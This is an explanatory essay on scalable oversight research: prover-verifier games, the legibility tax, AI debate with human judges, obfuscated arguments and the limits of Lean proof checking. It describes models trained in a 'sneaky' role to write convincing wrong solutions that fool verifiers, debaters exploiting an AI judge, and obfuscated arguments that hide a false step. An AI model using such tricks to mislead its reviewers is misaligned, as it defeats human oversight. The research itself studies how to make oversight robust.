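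In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered "no". The researchers then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the prover almost never succeeded. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated was fooled every time.

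Anil and colleagues proved that the game reliably leads to a complete and sound method only if the verifier commits to a way of judging before the prover chooses its strategy and before the verifier receives the problem. A verifier that commits after receiving the problem can give the right answer regardless of the prover's messages. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because any information would help the verifier catch it. If both choose at once, they may get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message.

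### What the definitions require

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models and school maths problems. Their prover writes a whole solution, and their verifier estimates whether its final answer is right. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z has the right answer and 0 if not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. The prover is checkable if two conditions hold:

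Completeness: for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every prover π′ of the same kind and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

Under this standard, the prover always finds the right answer and convinces the verifier, and no similar model can get any credit for a wrong answer. Real models can't meet it, so the researchers looked instead for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most right solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones when a prover tries to fool it.

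Their theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither could gain by changing strategy. They proved that a prover and verifier are in such an equilibrium if and only if the pair is complete and sound. Soundness follows because, if the verifier gave any credit to some wrong solution, a prover rewarded for convincing wrong solutions could earn more by switching to it, so the players would not have been in equilibrium.

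The theorem assumes that the prover can give any solution to any problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. It also assumes that the prover always earns more reward for a solution that fits its assigned role than for one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, more convincing ones earn more. The proof relies on a verifier that makes no mistakes at equilibrium, even though the method is meant for a weak verifier. The theorem shows that the game has a suitable goal, but not that training will reach it. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no such guarantee for neural networks.

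A verifier that learns from too few labelled examples may also be unsound. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) constructs a case where, if such a verifier accepts at least half of the good reasoning, it has at least a one in three chance of also accepting some faulty reasoning.

### A round of training

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems with known answers. They gave half of the problems to the verifier and half to the prover. Each round had two phases:

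1. **The verifier learns to score solutions.** It sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round these come from the untrained prover. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, including ones written to deceive.
2. **The prover learns to convince the verifier.** For each problem, an instruction tells the large model to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful role calls for a right solution, and the sneaky role for a wrong one with a subtle flaw. In both roles, the model earns more if the verifier finds the solution convincing.

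A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a labelled example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

To calculate the reward, the researchers compared each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. In an invented batch of four, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
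| Right and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution earns less than the incorrect but fairly convincing one, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The researchers also tried a reward that followed the theorem more closely, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers drifted into styles so different that even a tiny classifier could tell them apart. A verifier could then score well by recognizing the style, without checking the mathematics.

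OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) uses a math problem to show how the sneaky prover's errors changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna.

| Solution | Shawna's age | Her father's age |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, round 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
| Sneaky, round 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 9 = 36 |
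| Sneaky, round 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 5 × 15 = 75 |

Anyone who knows that five nines are 45 can catch the error from round 1. In round 3, every multiplication is correct, but the solution uses 5 in place of Aliya's age. A reader has to go back to the problem to notice this, as with the driver's average speed. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions showed a similar trend. The average portion became sounder over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution stayed bad.

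### Forty-five seconds per solution

To find out whether people benefit too, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They later excluded four whose verdicts were statistically no better than chance. The experiment produced 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person. Contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if they ran out of time. At 238 words per minute, a person can read about 180 words in 45 seconds, and the researchers told contractors in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything.

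Rewarding the baseline model only for correct final answers made its solutions harder to judge. They grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors took longer to judge them and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions the model wrote after less training. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where reviewers are most needed. The 45-second time limit probably exaggerates the effect, since a long solution is harder to judge that quickly even if every sentence is clear.

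The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, and contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were only about as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They were correct much more often than the starting model's solutions, but less often than those of the model trained for correctness alone.

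The paper's abstract adds that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This finding comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, which the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors had a minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, though practice should have made them better.

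The main experiment included no sneaky solutions. The wrong solutions that contractors saw were mistakes by models rewarded in training for correct answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can judge the helpful prover's ordinary errors. It provides almost no evidence about soundness for human readers, which depends on whether they can catch errors designed to convince them.

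### How weak the checker should be

The researchers varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used in its initial training:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover was inaccurate and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier each round |
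| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check solutions at all, so the prover learns nothing useful from its scores. With the smallest verifier, the prover wrote one solution to the problem about Shawna's father that repeatedly said it would define some useful concepts, and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier is as large as the prover, the two are so similar that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, which makes it hard to train a robust verifier.

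These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not rule out a simpler one, that the other verifier sizes might have done better with their own training settings. Some of the settings had been adjusted for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size and then used for all the others. Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. In separate attacks on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, no sneaky prover succeeded after the first round, while some attacks on smaller verifiers succeeded until round 4.

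If the method depends on the relative size of the prover and verifier, it may have to change as models improve. Human reviewers' ability stays roughly constant, so the gap between them and the prover keeps growing. A small verifier that resembles a person could eventually be too weak to train the largest models.

### The legibility tax

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when training also makes its answers checkable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that in Kirchner's experiment, the model trained with the game solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training only for correctness.

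A loss of 20 percentage points is large, but legibility may account for only part of it. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it clearly in the same text, and rough working often helps a model even if nobody else can read it. One model also played both roles, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it was also learning to produce wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues add that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. Comparing the game with that earlier version would be fairer.

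The tax may also have changed since 2024. Leading models now solve far harder problems than these, and when a problem is easy for a model, it may be able to explain its solution clearly with little loss of accuracy. The tax could still be large on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. Kim and Lee tried this by training a *solver* for correctness alone, then leaving it unchanged while they trained a *translator* with a version of the prover-verifier game. In its faithful role, the translator must rewrite the solver's solution while keeping the same answer. In its sneaky role, it writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer.

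This required a new definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues call a system complete if it always finds the right answer, while Kim and Lee require only that it convince the verifier whenever its answer is right, so a system that gets some problems wrong can still be checkable. Kim and Lee used this definition to prove a similar theorem about equilibrium.

They tested the method with Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,024 school maths problems:

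| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary game achieved only about a quarter of the solver's improvement, an even larger loss of accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues had found. But Kim and Lee's version of that game used different models, instructions and training methods. They also point out that its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could be a main cause of the low accuracy. The separate translator may therefore have helped mostly by letting the system do rough working before it wrote the final solution.

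The translator avoids the tax almost by design, because it has to repeat the solver's answer. It is harder to know whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their own examples is a reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the two roles produced nearly the same solution:

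| Step | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 42 | 42 |
| Today | 3 × 42 = 126 | 3 × 42 = 126 |
| Final answer | 168 | 126 |

The right answer is 168, but the faithful translation leaves out the step that produces it, 42 + 126. A hurried reader could easily prefer the sneaky version, whose answer matches the line above it. Before training, the faithful translation was longer but included the addition. This one example shows that a shorter solution can be harder to check, though not how often that happens.

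The training could not directly penalize the missing step, because the verifier learned only from whether final answers were right. Kirchner's verifier had the same limitation, although the contractors had to judge the whole solution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that right answers to school maths problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially when the problems are harder. A verifier trained to treat every such solution as correct may therefore learn to accept bad steps.

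In this test, 43% of the solver's answers were wrong. The faithful translator still has to present these answers, and in the theoretical version of the game it gets a higher reward if the verifier believes them, so its task becomes the same as the sneaky translator's. The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice penalizes a convincing translation of a wrong answer, but it penalizes an unconvincing one more. A tidy rewrite might therefore hide warning signs, such as confusion or contradictions, that were visible in the solver's own text.

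Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning it gives is different. To learn how the solver reached its answer, an investigator would still need the solver's original reasoning, which the method leaves unchanged.

### Harder problems and other rewards

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 45-second experiment, but researchers have tried related methods on other tasks. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) developed several new versions of the game and tested them by having language models check computer code.

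*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used harder reasoning problems, including logic puzzles and murder mysteries. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gave each part to three other models, the *listeners*, to finish. The first model earned a reward whenever a listener reached the same answer, even a wrong one.

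With this reward alone, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for one of the two models they trained. Adding a reward for correctness to the same training did not solve the problem, because the two rewards interfered with each other. Training for the listeners first and for correct answers afterwards worked better, raising accuracy to 1.8 points above the original, about one point lower than after training for correctness alone. This loss of about one point was much smaller than the loss in Kirchner's experiment.

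An AI grader also found the traces slightly more legible after training, with the average score rising from 93.2 to 94.1 out of 100. This difference may be too small to matter to a human reader. The method worked with listeners about as capable as the model, whereas Kirchner's verifiers had failed when they were the same size as the model. A likely reason is that training didn't reward the model for fooling its listeners, but this also means that the method doesn't prepare listeners for deception.

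Rewarding clear explanations can improve accuracy. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trained a model to predict which of two images people would prefer. Part of the reward depended on whether the model's explanation led a second model to the right choice. The trained model predicted preferences more accurately than one trained without that part of the reward.

A newer method, introduced by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, needs no verifier. It rewards a model when its reasoning trace is informative about its output. The reward depends on how much more probable the output is after the model's own trace than, on average, after a group of traces for the same problem. It is high when each output is likely only after its own trace, and zero when the output is equally likely after any of the traces. A model could cheat by inventing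 a private code that links traces to outputs, so the researchers also penalized the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace.

The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered an AI judge's average score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on difficult science questions. The new training method then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Because the method uses no verifier, the model has no particular checker to learn to fool. But a trace can be informative about an output without helping a reader decide whether the output is right.

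### Is a small model a fair stand-in for a person?

The best evidence that a small verifier can stand in for a human reader is that the helpful prover's solutions became easier for both the verifier and the contractors to judge. This surprised Kirchner and colleagues, but it makes sense for school maths, where both can follow a solution more easily if it proceeds in small steps.

On other kinds of text, people and models find different things difficult. Language models underestimate how much garden path sentences slow people down, and they don't get bored by a long solution. The weak models that Roytburg and colleagues used as readers produced similar rankings of which models wrote the most useful traces, with a correlation of 0.90. But the low ratings that people gave DeepSeek-R1's traces suggest that people may rank the models differently.

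The verifier also gets more practice than people do. In every round, it trains on solutions that were written to fool earlier verifiers and are labeled as wrong. The contractors never learned whether their verdicts were right. A sneaky solution that no longer fools the verifier might therefore still fool a person who has never seen that kind of trick. Showing reviewers sneaky solutions and then revealing the flaws could give them similar practice, but Kirchner and colleagues did not try this.

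A better test would give the same wrong solutions to people and to small verifiers and compare which ones each accepts. Similar overall accuracy would not be enough, because people and verifiers could miss different errors. A small model that misses different errors than people do is a poor substitute for a person during training, but it could be a useful second reviewer afterwards. If each misses 30% of the wrong solutions and their mistakes are independent, only 9% will get past both.

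## Debate and arguments too long to check

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier reads the whole solution. That works for a school maths problem, but some arguments are too long for anyone to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to judge a long argument by reading a small part of it. Two equally capable AI models state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers train both models to win, and afterwards they can use a model's opening answer without running a debate.

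In one example, two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They leave out other considerations, such as beaches, because a skilled debater goes straight to the point most likely to be decisive.

### One path through a large argument

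Suppose a claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on, and that one false claim anywhere makes the main claim false. One model defends the main claim. At each level, its opponent picks the sub-claim it considers false, and the debate moves to the ten claims beneath that one. The judge reads ten claims per level and has to decide only the last disputed one. If each claim is 20 words long, the reading times at 238 words per minute are:

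| Levels | Claims in the whole argument | Time to read them all | Claims the judge reads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,110 | 1.6 hours | 30 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 111,110 | 6.5 days without a break | 50 | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 11.1 billion | about 1,800 years | 100 | 8.4 minutes |

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. There are 25 below 100. Suppose a model claims that there are 26, with 15 of them below 50. The 15 is correct, so the opponent disputes the 11 claimed for the upper half. The model splits that half at 75, claiming six primes in the lower part and five in the upper, and the opponent disputes the five. After a few more splits, the model has to defend the claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge only needs to check that 91 is 7 times 13. For a limit of a billion, about 30 splits are enough.

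To estimate how much a judge could achieve this way, they used complexity theory. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q after the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The first model can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

A debater has a winning strategy if it can open with a statement that leaves it a good response to any reply, and so on until the judge agrees. With perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. But the result for debate assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If an argument has ten levels and each claim rests on ten others, there are ten billion claims at the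 bottom, and the opponent can expose a single false one only by picking the right branch ten times in a row.

### Are people good enough judges?

Debate also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question, and worried that people might side with whatever they already believed. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that machine-learning researchers could not answer it without help from people who study human reasoning. They suspected that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, so that judges above some level of ability would reach the truth, while debaters would learn to exploit the biases of judges below it. Nobody knew whether this threshold existed or which side of it people were on.

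"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, because the AI models of the time could not debate well. The questions included whether some people are reliably better judges, whether skill in judging one subject carries over to another, and whether restricting debaters to a certain style makes debates easier to judge. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, a layperson sided with the lying expert after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the judge was allowed to ask questions.

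### Tests with human judges

The first large tests of debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers questions about texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and workers had 90 seconds to search the text. Some workers had only the text, some also saw up to three quotations for each answer, of at most 250 characters each, and some saw the quotations and an argument of at most 500 characters for each answer. On about half of the questions, those with an especially tempting wrong answer, accuracy was 68% with the text alone, 73% with quotations, and 72% with quotations and arguments.

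The workers may have had too much text to get through. At full length, the arguments and quotations came to roughly 400 words, which take more than 90 seconds to read. In pilot tests, though, accuracy was nearly the same with a 60-second limit as with a 120-second one. Workers also slightly favoured longer arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of workers who chose the answer it supported by 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

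A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals, gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each decision, and let them abstain. The judges answered 75% of questions correctly without the arguments and about 72% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both experiments, the judges could search the story but could not question the debaters.

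Debate helped judges answer questions about a story they could not read. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Only the debaters could read the story, but software highlighted their verbatim quotations so that judges could trust them. For comparison, judges also questioned a single *consultant*, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultations. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading, compared with about 21 minutes for a whole story. The debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

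Short debates did not prevent lapses of attention. Judges got about 24 of the debates between people wrong. In 38% of these, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. (Some debates had more than one of these problems.)

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 88% of the time after a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue for one answer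 without an opponent, made them less accurate. The models that Wen and colleagues trained also had no opponent, and one might have exposed some of the evidence they invented.

Unlike the story experiments, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already had mainstream or sceptical views on claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, 8.6% of verdicts changed from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a consultation. Sceptics changed their verdicts in similar ways under both methods.

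The newest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also used no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were not experts, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

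| Study | Debaters | Limit on length | Quotations | Accuracy with debate | With one consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 750 characters a turn | Up to 250 characters a turn, certified by software | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same | The same | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 150 words a turn, 900 in all | Verified by software | 88% | 78% |
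| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 words a turn, 600 in all | No source text to quote | 58% | 49% |

Consultants could write twice as much per turn in the first two studies. Verified quotations gave judges some facts that neither side could fake, which may be one reason for the higher accuracy in the story experiments. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because Carro's judges had no training, judged one debate each, and often had a false belief to overcome. Still, people who choose the wrong side in more than four debates out of ten are not reliable overseers. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65%, but letting people discuss a debate before deciding did not improve it further.

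Weaker models are not an obvious replacement for human judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but none of the three small open models improved significantly, and one model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also review recent attempts to train models through debate, one of which improved accuracy on mathematical problems but led the debaters to learn to exploit their AI judge.

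### Errors that neither side can find

In the story experiments, an honest debater could usually search for a passage that exposed a lie. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, where there is no such passage to find, in front of lay judges screened for attention and critical reasoning. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, one that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

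Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the judge asks for details, the dishonest debater splits each range again, and every statement is still short and clear. In the example with the primes below 100, the opponent could count the primes in each half and so knew which half to examine.

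A judge might well find this argument suspicious, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledge, but they could not find a way to tell their obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones. They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks another claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two statements:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

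In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, only the first statement is false, and if A is true, only the second statement is false. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which statement to attack. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each statement in a similar way, and exactly one of the resulting statements will always be false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements.

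Suppose a judge checks some of these at random and never makes a mistake:

| Statements checked | Chance of finding no error in a sound argument | Chance of finding no error in the obfuscated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 512 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose a judge checks 100 of an argument's 1,024 statements at random and finds no error. If half of all such arguments are sound and the rest each contain one false statement, the chance that this one is sound rises from 50% to only 53%. A patient judge could check all 1,024 statements, but ten more rounds of splitting each statement in two would produce more than a million.

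Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long and as dependent on every step. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims when it was less than half written. Debaters also can't always write everything out for a program to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be too long even for an AI to produce. Barnes and Christiano's evidence consists of examples, so it doesn't show how often obfuscated arguments would arise in training.

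### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One model, the *prover*, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the *estimator*, only states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. In the last round, a person judges one small claim, and the prover receives

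reward = direction × (verdict − estimate)

The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The direction is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if the prover accepted it. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Rewards in earlier rounds are similar, but depend on whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its previous one.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and challenges the estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. If all ten are true and the prover can verify this, the same challenge gains 0.1 every time. The prover therefore earns a higher average reward for the sound argument than for the obfuscated one, even though nobody has found the false sub-claim.

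With 1,000 sub-claims, an estimator could give each a 99.9% chance of being true, still maintain that one is false, and lose only 0.001 to an honest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If those ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

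The main theorem covers an argument with d levels and has two parts:

- **Completeness:** An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** Against any prover, some estimator with somewhat more computing power can hold the average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more.

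A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, so the method does not reward a dishonest prover for choosing a fragile argument. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. The proven limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. Developers would also need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of levels. With ten levels and a ρ of 4, that is about a million debates. The theorem is about average rewards for idealised players, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

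Prover-estimator debate rejects correct arguments that depend on every step, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with Lean proofs and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Clearer sentences would do little about obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument contains 1,024 statements, one of them false, and a judge who checks the false one recognises the error half the time. If better wording made recognition certain, the chance of catching the error in 100 random checks would rise from about 5% to about 10%. Readability matters at the end of a debate, when a person has to judge a single claim, but it doesn't help anyone choose which claim to check. A rule to address this problem would have to limit how many steps an argument has, or how much its conclusion depends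 on any one of them.

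## Should oversight protocols require readable outputs?

A limit on the number of steps in an argument would be one kind of *readability constraint*, a rule that an output must meet some standard of readability or legibility before a developer rewards it or a reviewer accepts it. The case for making such rules part of oversight rests on five premises:

1. Human judgement still carries weight in the oversight of AI systems.
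2. People judge outputs less well when the outputs are hard to read.
3. Outputs will become harder to read if nothing prevents it.
4. Developers can measure how well reviewers are able to check an output, and not just how clear it looks.
5. The cost is acceptable.

Someone could accept the first three and still oppose a rule, because a bad measure would reward the appearance of clarity.

### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

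Machine checking is the best reason to doubt that people still need to read AI outputs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI's proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs, but a computer can find the determinant quickly even for a large table. The proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can find the permanent quickly for large tables. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's result gives a minimum for the number of operations needed. For a table with n rows, this minimum grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds every fixed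 power of n.

Both proofs have versions in Lean, a proof checker. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). They are long partly because Lean requires every step, while a proof for human readers skips the obvious ones, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that no mathematician had yet gone through all of Anthropic's proof. Lean has checked every step, so nobody has to go through the proof to know that its steps are valid.

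But Lean doesn't compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper, so a person has to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives this example:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all a, b, c and n in ℕ with n ≥ 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem covers only positive whole numbers. In Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would eventually notice this mistake, since a false statement has no proof for Lean to accept. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the code required positive numbers but also required n to be a multiple of four, Lean would accept a proof of it, although Fermat himself settled that case in the 17th century.

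Lean code that comes with a paper may not cover the paper's main theorem, and this happens often enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, so the mistake would be the reader's if they assumed Lean had checked the main result.

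A proof described as "machine-verified" can still be wrong. The P versus NP problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, while Arthanari's (2026) *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* offers one that P = NP. At least one of them must have an error outside the steps that Lean checks. Mintpath's code takes two statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so a reader has to examine those too.

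How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture is about long lists of equations, each of which gives the difference between two unknown numbers in clock arithmetic. According to the conjecture, even if some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This statement fits in two sentences, but a reader would still have to check how the code defines each term.

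Other statements are far longer. The company Axiom recently had an AI system prove in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Machine checking lets a reader skip about 98% of the code, but the rest is still a lot for one person to check correctly.

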